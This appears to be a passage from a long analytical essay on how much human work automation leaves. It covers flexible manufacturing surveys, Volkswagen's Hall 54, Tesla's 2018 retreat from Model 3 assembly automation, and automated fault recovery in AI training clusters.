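Kemelhor saw two other Japanese plants with large engineering staffs. At Yamazaki's Minokamo plant, 60 of about 300 employees were engineers. A Seiko plant that made alarm clocks and similar products employed about 700 people, including 60 engineers and technicians who designed the clocks and both designed and maintained the machines that made them. If a spring kept jamming in a feeder, they could change either the spring or the feeder. This is close to the arrangement Jaikumar recommended, although the staff numbers don't prove that it caused the plants' success.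 A machine-tool maker like Yamazaki would need many engineers anyway to design the tools it sells.

A survey by the US National Bureau of Standards covers more systems but has less detail on how companies ran them. In *A Survey of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Implementations*, Darrow (1986) identified 258 systems and analysed 253, leaving out four in Taiwan and one in Korea. The table gives the results by region. Lot size is the number of identical parts a system makes before it switches to another part.

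| Region | Systems | Share of all machine tools in the systems | Lot sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 107 | 31.5% | Typically more than 50 |
| United States | 64 | 25.2% | Mostly small |
| Japan | 59 | 30.9% | Mostly small |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 12.4% | Only two systems with data |

Darrow took the small American lots as a sign of high flexibility, which seems to contradict Jaikumar. But lot size is different from variety. A system that makes only three kinds of part can switch between them after every ten pieces, and so run small lots without needing a new program. American companies may have had plenty of short-term flexibility but used little of their long-term flexibility.

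The survey also has serious limits. Darrow had no money for visits, telephone interviews or questionnaires and relied on published articles, but companies are more likely to publicise systems that work. When an article didn't mention the number of machine tools, Darrow assumed two, which probably makes Western Europe's share too low. *Postindustrial Manufacturing* is therefore a better source on how people used the systems, while Darrow's survey is more useful for locating them.

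### How product variety affects the amount of human work

A simple calculation shows why variety matters so much:

human hours a year = (new products × engineering hours per product) + (changeovers × hours per changeover) + (parts made × tending hours per part)

Suppose a plant makes 100,000 parts a year. All its products are new, and it makes each one in ten batches. Each product takes 80 hours of engineering, each changeover takes two hours, and tending the machines takes 0.02 hours per part.

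| New products a year | Parts per batch | Engineering | Changeovers | Tending | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 102,000 |

If an employee works 1,700 hours a year, the plant needs about two people when it makes ten products and about 60 when it makes the same number of parts across 1,000 products. Running the machines unattended would cut labour by two-thirds with ten products but by only 2 per cent with 1,000.

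If the plant in the last case had made all 1,000 products the year before, it could reuse the fixtures and programs, and the total would fall from 102,000 hours to 22,000. New products require far more human work than small batches of old ones, at least while engineering a product takes 80 hours. If software reduced that to eight hours, the total with 1,000 new products would be 30,000 hours, and changeovers would become the largest item.

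Companies can limit this work by automating only the products they make most often. They can automate most of their output this way, even if people still make most of the product types. A British electronics company that Bessant describes had about 1,600 types of circuit board, of which 840 were in active production. The company planned its automatic system around 220 of these, which accounted for more than 70 per cent of output. The other 620 active types made up less than 30 per cent, so engineering work on any one of them would have taken much longer to recover its cost.

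Seiko's clock plant divided the work on a single product in a similar way. Its lathes ran day and night with very few people, and a semi-automatic line assembled the movements, but workers put the movements into their cases by hand. The plant made movements for children's, kitchen and desk clocks, so the cases probably varied more than the movements. Kemelhor reports that Seiko automated a job if doing so would replace one operator per shift for a year, which saved about $150,000. A machine for one style of case would rarely have met that test.

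Adidas had trouble with a product that kept changing. Its highly automated Speedfactories in Ansbach, Germany, and Atlanta, in the United States, were meant to make sports shoes close to customers and respond quickly to fashion. Adidas closed both by 2020 for economic reasons and transferred some of their production methods to suppliers in Asia. Its suppliers and most of its shoemaking expertise were already there, and it could use existing capacity better and apply the methods to more kinds of shoe.

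Critics argued that the Speedfactories had been too specialised. They mainly made a few types of running shoe, and a shoe with different materials or a different method of joining the sole to the upper might have needed different equipment. Adidas's wish to make a wider range of shoes partly supports this criticism. But wages and the distance from suppliers also counted against the two plants, and a factory that made the same shoe every year might have closed too, so the closures don't show on their own that product variety makes automation impractical.

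### Whether improvement depends on manual work

In the 2010s Toyota restored some manual lines, including one where workers forged crankshafts by hand. The company argued that people who only feed parts into a machine never learn enough about the process to improve it. Workers who had shaped the metal could see where the process wasted material or effort, and engineers could then build their improvements into the automatic lines.

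Bainbridge also wanted people to keep their manual skills, but so that they could take over when a machine failed. Taking over requires regular practice on every shift. Toyota wanted people who could find better methods, and for that purpose a company could keep a few skilled people on one manual line and apply what they learn at all its plants.

Jaikumar described the same problem at Beretta. An operator who writes a program in effect copies his own skill into the machine. If the copy is perfect, he has no job left, or a very dull one. Jaikumar concluded that managers must keep introducing new products and processes to occupy their skilled people, or the company may lose its ability to innovate. Each operator on Beretta's new barrel line was responsible for 14 operations, compared with about three on a traditional line, and could improve the programs at the machine. But Jaikumar also pointed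 out that a finished program costs nothing to copy and runs on any machine with the same configuration. A company can therefore grow without hiring more skilled workers, though it still needs some to improve.

The opposing view is that computers can generate programs from design data, test them in simulation and correct them using sensors, so nobody needs to learn the job by hand first. Engineers have been working on this for decades. In another keynote in Ranta's collection, Hans-Jürgen Warnecke of the Fraunhofer Institute in Stuttgart described a demonstration plant with an assembly cell that built circuit boards. While one robot worked in one half of the cell, a second robot set up the other half for the next board. A computer took each component's position from the design files and ran the same standard program module to pick it up, measure it with a camera and insert it. The cell corrected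 for crooked wires during the movement.

Warnecke claimed that the cell could assemble "completely new products without programming", but a new product meant a new arrangement of components on a circuit board. Engineers had already written the module, chosen the grippers and decided how components would reach the robots. The cell could take on another board with almost no new programming, but it couldn't have switched to assembling pumps. It was also a demonstration for visiting companies, so claims about its advantages are weaker evidence than years of commercial production would be.

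Machines have since taken over some physical changeover work too, such as changing the chuck jaws at Fanuc's 2024 motor-parts factory. This is consistent with Toyota's view, because switching to a known set of jaws is different from discovering that another shape would work better.

A simulation can try thousands of robot movements overnight and may find a faster one that no worker would have thought of. But it can only vary what engineers put into the model, so it would miss a fault such as a changed screw coating, which a worker handling the screws may notice at once. Toyota's argument is therefore strongest for problems that nobody has measured yet, and much weaker for choosing a cutting speed or a robot's path, where the important variables are known and a computer can test far more combinations than a person.

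## Over-automation at Tesla in 2018 and at earlier carmakers

By the early 1990s machines did nearly all the pressing and welding in a car plant, but people still did most of the general assembly, the stage at which components go into the painted body. Several carmakers ran into serious trouble when they tried to automate this stage in the 1980s, and so did Tesla when it tried with its Model 3 in 2017 and 2018.

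### Carmakers that tried it earlier

*Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, Jürgens's history of automation at Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, gives the share of production steps that machines performed in each part of a car plant around 1990.

| Plants | Machining | Press shop | Body shop | Paint shop | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese carmakers, 1993 (most automated lines) | 93% | 94% | 91% | 51% | 10% |
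| Volkswagen, Wolfsburg, 1991 | Not given | 95% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Average US plant, 1989 | Not given | Not given | 94% | 59% | 1.5% |

These percentages usually cover only direct labour.

The American figure for assembly, 1.5 per cent, is surprisingly low given that General Motors had invested heavily in automation during the 1980s. Lean Blog's *Toyota vs. Tesla* (2018) puts the spending under Roger Smith, then GM's chief executive, at an estimated $90 billion. It attributes the breakdowns and quality problems that followed to GM's failure to fix its management first. The estimate is rough, and a sum that large probably includes much more than robots. The 1.5 per cent average also covers other companies, but it suggests that very little of GM's spending had changed how Americans assembled cars.

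In 1983 Volkswagen opened Hall 54 in Wolfsburg, where it automated 25 per cent of assembly when the world average was below 5 per cent. *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (Heßler, 2014) describes how machines fitted the drive belts, brake lines, exhaust, battery, fuel tank, engine and gearbox, and put the spare wheel in the car. Volkswagen's staff magazine wrote that such precise equipment ought to work without errors and monitor itself.

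The lines stopped constantly, and production engineers nicknamed the place "Hölle 54", or Hell 54. The engineer in charge said that the robots worked only if everything fitted to a tenth of a millimetre, and often it didn't. A worker would throw away a screw with a bad thread, but the robot drove it in, a red lamp came on, and the line stopped until somebody found out what was wrong. Many of these faults came from the press shop, the body shop or a supplier, so improving the robots would not have removed them.

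Volkswagen needed 85 line operators, trained for a year and a half, to diagnose faults in the hall, and 130 maintenance workers to service and repair the robots. Another 60 people did the simplest work, placing parts in the machines. Total employment fell from 5,000 to 4,000. If the quarter of tasks that were automated had taken a quarter of the workers, 1,250 jobs would have gone. The actual fall was 250 smaller, which is close to the 275 people who ran, repaired and loaded the machines. The match may be a coincidence, since some tasks take much longer than others, but it is roughly what one would expect when a company replaces direct labour with equipment that needs looking after.

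Jürgens considers the breakdowns less important than the hall's lack of flexibility. Robots made up only 2.5 per cent of the automatic equipment, and most cars went through long rows of transfer machines, which do the same operations on every car. Volkswagen had underestimated how quickly the number of models and options would grow. It had to restructure the hall within a few years and abandoned the concept in 1997. But the new assembly lines had more robots than the old ones, and the abstract of Heßler's article, *Volkswagen's Hall 54 and the Limits of Automation*, describes a move to "adapted" automation. The automated share of assembly at Wolfsburg settled at about a third and remained at that level in 2012.

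Fiat had similar problems at its highly automated Cassino plant in the 1980s. According to Heßler, the assembly work proved too complex, the equipment stood still too often, and productivity and quality were lower than Fiat had expected.

Toyota's attempt came later and was more cautious. Short of workers at the end of the 1980s, it automated assembly at its Tahara plant and, as an alternative, designed its Kyushu plant around better working conditions. Jürgens reports that Toyota judged the automation at Tahara a failure and dismantled it, but considered Kyushu a success. In 2018 Toyota presented a new assembly hall with only one robot, at its Takaoka plant, as a model for the future.

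### Tesla's plan and the first months of production

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wanted a factory he called an "alien dreadnought". MIT Technology Review's *Tesla's Next Broken Promise* describes a plant with almost no human workers, where machines would build cars faster than any other carmaker. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Hell for Elon Musk Is a Midsize Sedan* reports that Musk had the engineers who designed the Model 3 also invent its production process. Tesla bought two automation companies, Grohmann in Germany and Perbix in Minnesota.

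One supplier told Bloomberg Businessweek that Tesla had planned to take 28 months to reach mass production of the Model 3, but cut 15 months from that schedule after seeing the demand. Musk promised as many as 200,000 Model 3s by the end of 2017, but Tesla made fewer than 2,700.

The next target was 5,000 cars a week. The table shows production, using figures from Tesla's shareholder letters and Bloomberg Businessweek. The total for the second quarter of 2018 is calculated from Tesla's forecast that 50,000 cars in the third quarter would be a 75 per cent increase.

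| Period | Model 3s made | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2017 | Just under 2,700 | About 100 |
| January to March 2018 | 9,766 | About 750 |
| Best week of April 2018 | 2,270 | – |
| April to June 2018 | About 28,600 | About 2,200 |
| Last week of June 2018 | 5,031 | – |
| July to September 2018 (Tesla's forecast) | 50,000–55,000 | 3,850–4,230 |

Tesla reached its target in one exceptional week. It repeated a rate of about 5,000 cars a week several times in July, but its third-quarter forecast implied an average well below that.

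A rate of 5,000 cars a week wasn't especially fast for a car plant either. On Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), in early May, a Barclays analyst pointed out that it meant one car every two minutes if the plant ran around the clock, compared with 50 to 60 seconds at the best plants. Musk and his colleagues replied that assembly ran for fewer hours and that the analyst hadn't allowed for downtime. At 120 hours a week, the interval would be 86 seconds. Even so, Tesla's automation was struggling to reach a speed that other carmakers exceeded with mostly manual assembly.

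In its letter to shareholders that month, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly". It had returned to manual or partly automated work at two steps of general assembly, on part of the battery module line and in part of the system that moves materials around the factory. It maintained that automation had been very successful in the vast majority of Model 3 production.

Battery modules, the blocks of cells that make up a battery pack, had been the main bottleneck for months. The automatic line for packing the cells did not work, so for a time people packed them by hand. In an earnings call quoted by the Lean Enterprise Institute, Musk told investors that a replacement line was already working in Germany and would arrive in March, and that the only question was "disassembly, transport, and reassembly". By May the German line was still not installed, but Tesla had largely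 overcome the bottleneck by adding several partly automated lines and improving the original ones. Musk also said that, after large improvements, one fully automated zone of module production had reached a rate of 3,000 cars a week. Engineers had therefore made some of the failed automation work by spending more time on it, though Tesla turned out not to need all of the automation to meet the target.

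### The robot that placed fibreglass mats

Musk's favourite example of a mistake was a robot he called "fluffer bot". Guided by a camera system, it was supposed to pick up fibreglass mats and bond them to the top of the battery pack. Like wiring harnesses, the mats are hard for robots to handle because they are soft and don't keep their shape. The robot often failed to pick up a mat or misplaced it, and the production line kept breaking down.

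The robot needed expensive maintenance engineers around the clock, and Musk said they cost far more than paying workers to place the mats would have. His claim is easy to believe. Analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein assumed that spring that a robot engineer cost $100 an hour and an assembly worker $30. At those rates, having one engineer on duty around the clock costs $16,800 a week. Spread over 5,000 cars, this is $3.36 a car, which would pay a worker for nearly seven minutes. Over the 2,270 cars Tesla made in its best week of April, it is $7.40 a car, or almost 15 minutes of a worker's pay. Laying a mat on a battery pack should take much less time than either.

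Musk added that Tesla's gross margin might not fully reflect the cost of the engineers. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the cars. Maintenance is indirect labour, so a manager who looked only at direct labour could have counted the robot as a saving even though Tesla was losing money on it.

Engineers had spent months automating the installation of the mats before Musk asked whether the car needed them. Tesla tested a car with and without the mats and found no difference in the noise inside, so the task had been unnecessary.

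More reliable equipment would not have corrected this mistake. If the robot had worked perfectly, or if workers had placed the mats without difficulty, Tesla might have kept fitting the useless mats for years. The breakdowns gave somebody a reason to question the part. When Fanuc automated the assembly of its motor controller, by contrast, its engineers also cut the number of parts almost in half.

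Tesla also did unnecessary work that didn't involve robots. Every battery pack had an opening for a front motor, and on cars without a front motor Tesla covered the opening with a sealed plate. Musk pointed out that this added cost, a production step and another thing that could fail.

### Conveyors and robotic lifters

Tesla had also automated the movement of parts to the assembly line. In an April 2018 interview, reported in CBS News' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, stressed but "optimistic," predicts big increase*, Musk agreed that robots had in some cases slowed production. He said Tesla had a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that didn't work, and had got rid of all of it. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, teams of workers then moved the parts.

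The main assembly line, GA3, also had trouble with its parts supply. Tesla (2018) explained in its August letter that it had designed GA3 to use hundreds of robotic lifters to bring components to the line. The lifters were often out of service, and the line was so dense that increasing production was much more complicated than Tesla had expected.

The conveyors and the lifters may have belonged to the same system, since Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the conveyance system Tesla removed included 500 machines for lifting parts. If they did, Musk's interview and the August letter describe the same large failure. Tesla does not say how many lifters GA3 still used by August.

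Tesla did not publish the lifters' downtime either. But so many machines feeding one line have to be extremely reliable, for the same reason as stations in series. Suppose the line needs all 500 lifters, and each works 99.9 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all 500 are working only 61 per cent of the time. If each works 99 per cent of the time, the line hardly ever runs. A stock of parts beside each station would keep cars moving while technicians repaired a lifter, but a densely packed line has little room for stock. Workers with carts are slower and cost more per trip, but if one is delayed, another can usually bring the part.

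### The assembly line in the tent

To reach 5,000 cars a week sooner, Tesla built another assembly line, GA4, in a large tent beside the factory. Fortune (2018) reported from city documents that the tent covered 137,250 square feet (about 12,750 square metres). Tesla used equipment left over from its other lines, including parts of the conveyance system it had removed. The Barclays analyst Brian Johnson, who had met Tesla's investor relations staff, expected GA4 to start out fully manual and become automated in steps, whereas Tesla had begun with the automation at GA3.

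Max Warburton of Bernstein called the GA4 tent "preposterous" and compared it to an army servicing vehicles in a war zone. But the line met Tesla's needs. Tesla wrote in August that GA4's layout and processes were similar to those of the older Model S and Model X line, and that its quality and production cost roughly matched GA3's.

This comparison is the best evidence on whether the extra automation was worthwhile, because both lines made the same car in the same place at the same time. If the costs were equal, the more automated line was not saving Tesla any money by the summer of 2018. However, Tesla did not publish the figures behind the claim or say whether they included the cost of the equipment. GA3 was also still running below its intended speed, and its cost per car would have fallen as production rose.

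Tesla relied heavily on people that summer. AIwire (2018), citing the New York Times, reports that Tesla was hiring about 400 workers a week for assembly tasks such as bolting in seats. *The Agility, Persistence, and Pain Behind Tesla's Model 3 Manufacturing Turnaround* (Morris, 2018) reports that workers told the Times they worked 10 or 12 hours a day, up to six days a week. Tesla was also improving its software, removing unnecessary welds and testing robots above their rated speeds. Because Tesla changed so many other things in the same two months, the increase from 2,270 to 5,031 cars a week doesn't show how much it gained by removing robots.

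### What stayed automated

Most of the factory remained highly automated, including stamping, body welding, the paint shop, powertrain assembly and battery pack assembly, according to Tesla in August. Electrek reports that Tesla told Bloomberg the line that builds the car's body was 95 per cent automated, including the loading and transfer of parts. On the same line, 47 robots measured each body at 1,900 points to a precision of 0.15 millimetres. Assembly robots need bodies this consistent, and Volkswagen had not been able to supply them reliably in Hall 54.

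The seats are an example of how finely Tesla ended up dividing work between robots and people. At a separate seat factory nearby, more than a dozen robots assembled the front seats, and Tesla claimed that no people were involved in that area. In the main factory, robots lifted the seats into the car, which Tesla valued because the work is hard on people's backs and shoulders. But the robots were bad at bolting the seats down and connecting their wiring, so people took over both jobs. Morris notes that some parts of the Model 3 line needed far fewer workers than the equivalent parts of the Model S and Model X lines.

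Tesla's claims about quality are less certain. In May it described the Model 3 as the highest-quality car it had ever made and gave automation much of the credit. In August it claimed only that quality was "on par with" that of the Model S and Model X. Lean Blog mentions that inspectors were finding defects in more than nine out of ten cars after assembly, and that Tesla declined to provide its own rate.

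In its August letter, Tesla also put general assembly, excluding the components, at about 3 per cent of the cost of a Model 3. If a car cost $40,000 to make, this would be $1,200. Automating all of assembly could save at most that much, and in practice much less, because the machines cost money too. But a car can't leave the factory until it is assembled, so problems at this stage delayed the sale of the whole car. Tesla had a reason to mention the small share, since it made the retreat from automation look unimportant, but it is an equally good argument against having automated assembly so ambitiously.

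### Bernstein's calculation

A few weeks before Tesla's admission, Warburton and his Bernstein colleague A. M. Sacconaghi had argued that automating assembly would not pay even if it worked. Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla* quotes their estimate. They assumed that assembling a car takes ten hours of labour and that an ordinary plant automates less than 5 per cent of the tasks. If Tesla automated half, it would save five hours at $30 an hour, or $150 a car. It would also need an hour of a robot engineer's time at $100, reducing the net saving to $50.

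On the other side was the equipment. Tesla appeared to have spent $4,000 more than a normal carmaker for each car of annual capacity. Over a seven-year production run, this adds about $570 to the cost of every car:

net cost per car = $4,000 / 7 − ($150 − $100) ≈ $520

The result depends far more on the cost of the equipment than on the cost of maintenance. If the robots had needed no engineers, Tesla would still have lost about $420 a car. Even if it had automated all ten hours of work without hiring anybody, the $300 saved would not have covered the depreciation. With half the work automated, wages would have had to be about $134 an hour for Tesla to break even.

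The $4,000 figure is therefore the weakest. The analysts calculated it from Tesla's total spending, and they admitted that few outsiders had seen the plant at the time. Tesla made more of its car in-house, including the seats, than most carmakers do, so some of the money probably paid for work that other companies leave to suppliers. If assembly automation accounted for only a tenth of the difference, the extra depreciation would be $57 a car and Tesla would nearly break even.

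Tesla disputed that it had spent too much. Deepak Ahuja, its chief financial officer, told analysts in May that depreciation would be well below $2,000 a car at about 5,000 cars a week, a figure he believed was well below most competitors'. Musk argued that a company that can double the speed of an existing line doesn't have to pay for a second one. That argument is reasonable when the automation runs fast, but GA3 was too slow, and Tesla had to build a second line.

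### Why the automation failed

Warburton, who researched car manufacturing in an MIT-based programme before moving to Wall Street, blamed the type of work being automated. "Automation in final assembly doesn't work," he wrote. The earlier cases largely support him. Volkswagen, Fiat and Toyota had different products, workforces and management, but all three had trouble with final assembly. That stage involves soft parts, cables and awkward movements inside the car body, and small errors from all the earlier stages accumulate there.

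Even so, "doesn't work" is too strong. Volkswagen kept about a third of its assembly automated for two decades. Tesla reported in May that it had cut back automation at only two of the fewer than 50 steps on a general assembly line, though it did not say how many of those steps had been automated. Two of the three areas where Tesla reduced automation, battery modules and material flow, fell outside Bernstein's definition of final assembly as putting parts into the car.

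Product variety, the main problem in Jürgens's account of Volkswagen's Hall 54, does not explain much of the failure of automation at Tesla either. Tesla had removed much of this variety from the Model 3, which had one standard body frame, compared with more than 80 for the Model S, and a simplified wiring harness. Until mid-2018, Tesla delivered only one version of the battery and interior.

Many manufacturing experts thought Tesla had automated its processes before it understood them. Bernstein's analysts noted that Japanese carmakers get a process right before bringing in robots, whereas Tesla had done the reverse. IndustryWeek's *Tesla vs. TPS* presents the dispute as the latest in a long argument between advocates of lean management and advocates of computer-integrated manufacturing, which began in the early 1980s. Liker (2018) gives an example of the Japanese approach in *Don’t count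 humans out*. Mitsuru Kawai, who spent most of his career making transmission parts at Toyota, had a standing order to raise productivity by 2 per cent every month. When he started, people did most of the work by hand, and five decades later the processes were almost completely automated.

This explanation fits the fibreglass mats very well. A few weeks of building battery packs by hand, with someone asking what each part was for, might have shown that the mats were useless before anyone designed a robot to place them. The explanation also fits what Musk told CBS News, that Tesla had put too much new technology into the Model 3 at once and should have introduced it in stages.

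But a stable process doesn't by itself make assembly easy to automate. Toyota is better than almost anyone at stabilising a process, yet it abandoned the automation at Tahara and used one robot at Takaoka. Kawai succeeded in forging and machining, where the parts are rigid and other carmakers also automated heavily.

The third possibility is that Tesla tried to increase production too fast. It gave itself two and a half years to design, test and build the car, compared with about five at a traditional carmaker, and then cut the time for reaching mass production by more than half. Michelle Hill, a manufacturing expert at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, told Bloomberg Businessweek that Toyota would never try a new manufacturing system with a new workforce on a car nobody had built before. With more time, Tesla's engineers could have tested the lifters before thousands of cars a week depended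 on them. By August, GA3 alone was making close to 5,000 cars a week, so some of its problems were probably ones any new line would have.

Volkswagen ran Hall 54 for 14 years, but time alone was not enough to make it succeed. Another year of work on Tesla's mat robot would only have improved how it placed the mats, and the car didn't need them.

The three explanations therefore account for different parts of the failure. The rushed schedule is the most likely reason so many systems failed at once and each failure was so expensive. Automating too early explains the wasted work on the mats and probably much of the trouble with the conveyors. The difficulty of assembly itself best explains why carmakers with more time and experience also automated only a third of it or less.

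### A temporary retreat

Tesla told shareholders in May 2018 that it had reduced automation only temporarily and was working "to eventually have full automation take back over". Ahuja said much of the extra labour would disappear once production was stable and Tesla had worked out how to automate where it made sense.

Musk was less consistent. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that in April he called the excessive automation a mistake. On the May call he spoke of temporarily reducing automation in assembly, but he also said that some tasks suit people and others suit machines, and that Tesla's costs would probably fall if it got rid of the stations that were poorly suited to robots. On that reasoning, Tesla would have no reason to return those tasks to robots unless robots became much better or cheaper. People kept placing and bolting parts at Tesla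 mainly because of cost.

Tesla set no date for returning to full automation and did not repeat the promise in its August letter. Instead, it planned to get more cars out of its existing lines, and it cut its planned 2018 capital spending from just under $3 billion to less than $2.5 billion. Musk said the Model 3 could have been much easier to produce, and that Tesla would design its next car, the Model Y, with manufacturing in mind because "we do not want to go through this pain again".

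Carmakers have since reduced assembly work by redesigning the car as well as by adding robots. Assembly, a trade magazine, credits Tesla with popularising large die castings, which replace many body parts with one. Volkswagen planned to use them at Trinity, a new plant in Wolfsburg, where it hoped to start production in 2026 and condense 50 parts into one. Sebastian Schmickartz, the plant's chief production officer, said assembly was still 90 per cent manual. He was aiming for 20 to 30 per cent automation, about what Volkswagen had achieved in Hall 54 in 1983.

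## Keeping the computers and training runs of an AI lab going

An AI laboratory's factory is its data centre, a building full of computers with its own power supply and cooling. Most of the computing happens on accelerators, chips that do very large numbers of simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). A server often holds eight GPUs, and network cards, cables and switches join thousands of servers into a cluster.

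A training run is the largest job a cluster does. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, software feeds the model batches of text, measures how badly the model predicts the next word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this step for weeks or months. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives rewards when it succeeds.

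Each GPU handles part of the model or part of the text, and all must exchange results at every step. If one fails, the whole job usually stops, as would a production line with thousands of stations in series and no buffers between them.

Unlike a production line, though, a training run can return to an earlier state. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to continue. After a failure, it loads the latest checkpoint and repeats only the steps since then.

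### How often a training run stops

Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model over 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of failures on a smaller cluster, reports that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives one every 2.78 hours for the same run, which would be about 466 interruptions. That figure may include planned interruptions.

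One failure every 3.1 hours among 16,384 GPUs works out at one every 5.8 years for each GPU and its share of the servers and network, so the equipment was not especially unreliable. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* gives the same estimate. According to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on how GPUs communicate, network links alone would probably cause a failure within half an hour in a cluster of that size, even if each link lasted five years on average.

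More reliable servers reduce interruptions, but companies have used them to build bigger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a run on 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, at eight GPUs to a server. The larger run had a 40 per cent lower rate per server but still stopped every 2.6 hours.

At Meta's failure rate, the chance of an eight-hour night without an interruption was about 8 per cent. If a person had needed an hour to deal with each interruption, the cluster would have stood idle for almost a third of the 54 days.

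### How software took over the restarts

When Meta trained OPT-175B, which came before Llama 3, dealing with failures took up 56 per cent of the training time, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures. That figure comes from a survey of other companies' reports, so it is at least third-hand. For Llama 3, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) puts effective training time above 90 per cent and attributes this to automated recovery. The run on 32,000 GPUs achieved 95 to 97 per cent.

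To stay above 90 per cent with a stop every 3.1 hours, Meta could lose no more than about 19 minutes each time, including the steps it had to repeat. An engineer on call might need that long to wake up and read the error messages. Wan and colleagues write that the usual procedure of stopping the job, having somebody find the cause and then resuming could take from several hours to days.

The ByteRobust system runs training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It checks the network, the GPUs and the operating system every few seconds. If a GPU has disappeared, the software stops the job and replaces that GPU's server with a spare. It waits to see whether a faulty network connection recovers, because many do. If the job crashes for no obvious reason, the software tests the GPUs and the network. If the tests find nothing, it restarts the job. If the job crashes again, the software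 removes the engineers' latest code changes and tries once more.

When none of this works, ByteRobust runs a shortened version of the job on small groups of servers. In the paper's example, 24 servers first run in six groups of four, and the group with servers 12 to 15 fails. The software then forms new groups by taking every sixth server, and the group with servers 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only server 13 was in both failed groups, which points to it as the faulty one.

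A job can also freeze without producing any error. ByteRobust then compares what each process was doing and drops the group of servers containing the processes that differ from the rest. On 9,600 GPUs it may drop eight servers when only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts this because the other servers can resume work while engineers look for the cause. Toyota's team leaders likewise get a line moving first and investigate afterwards.

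This works because any spare server can replace any other in the cluster, whereas a production line needs a separate spare for each station. Wan and colleagues calculated that four spares would be enough 99 per cent of the time for a job on 1,024 servers.

Frequent checkpoints save even more time. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure destroys an average of 15 minutes of work, which at Meta's failure rate would be about 8 per cent of the run. ByteRobust saves a checkpoint in the servers' own memory at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9 per cent.

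ByteDance reports up to 97 per cent productive time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Its paper divides the incidents among four automatic mechanisms but counts only those that the mechanisms resolved, so it doesn't show how often people had to step in. Still, nobody could reach 97 per cent at this scale by restarting jobs by hand, so restarting is now largely automatic.

### Faults without an error message

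The table shows how long ByteRobust took to get a job running again once it had located the fault.

| Fault | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| GPU unavailable or GPU memory error | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Network error | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Error in a program running on the GPU | 93 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Operating system crash | 109 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Invalid number in the results | 71 minutes | 2 hours |

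Invalid numbers take so much longer because they have many possible causes, including bad training data, a programming mistake and a GPU that calculates wrongly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Like a machine tool that has drifted, the GPU keeps working, but its wrong answers can affect the whole model because all the GPUs combine their results.

According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training to silent corruption, and Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. The run on 32,000 GPUs had 37 interruptions from invalid numbers or silent corruption, between 5 and 6 per cent of the total. Engineers often had to investigate these themselves and took between several hours and several days to find the causes. They traced all 37 to seven servers.

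ByteDance had similar trouble. Its engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one frozen job, and in another case they needed over eight hours of stress tests to find the servers that were corrupting data. The chip maker's diagnostic tool caught only 70 per cent of such faults.

People did this work because no available tool could do it reliably, though that may change. Wan and colleagues expect some of their workarounds to become less necessary as diagnostic tools for new GPUs mature, and their method of regrouping servers already automates part of the search. But each new generation of chips brings unfamiliar faults, and engineers who see such a fault only once every week or two get little practice, as Bainbridge warned.

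A server that only slows down can also go unnoticed. *MCCL* calls this a grey failure. The slow server delays thousands of others at every step, and the delay can persist for thousands of steps because nothing has stopped.

### Changing the program during a run

Engineers stop many training jobs on purpose. Over three months ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. In 9,582 of those incidents, or 17 per cent, somebody had interrupted a job to change the code or the data.

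Engineers make these changes partly because some problems appear only at full scale. They also adjust settings when the model stops improving as expected, or install a faster version of the program. ByteDance lost less time to such interruptions by letting changes that aren't urgent wait for the next breakdown, or for 24 hours at most, so that the restart also installed the new code.

New kinds of model need more of this attention. During the three-month job, which trained a conventional model, engineers changed the code or data 20 times, about once every four and a half days. They made 31 such changes, about one a day, during a one-month job that trained a newer design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text.

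The changes were worth the interruptions because they let ByteDance's engineers train the conventional model 1.25 times as fast as at the start of the run, and the newer one 1.58 times as fast. By comparison, raising productive time from 90 to 97 per cent yields only about 8 per cent more work from the same machines.

Engineers also cause some of the failures. In one month of large jobs, Wan and colleagues traced the causes of 92 incidents with three common symptoms. Faulty code caused 47 and the infrastructure caused 45. A lab that stopped changing its program would have fewer failures, but it would also give up most of these gains in speed. Of the tasks in this section, changing the program is probably the one that code-writing software is most likely to take over, so the reason people did it in 2025 may soon stop applying.

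### Replacing the parts

ByteRobust can drop a faulty server from a job, but the server stays in its rack until somebody repairs or replaces it. *ReviveMoE* cites IBM's AI clusters, where hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month and many failures needed repair by the vendor.

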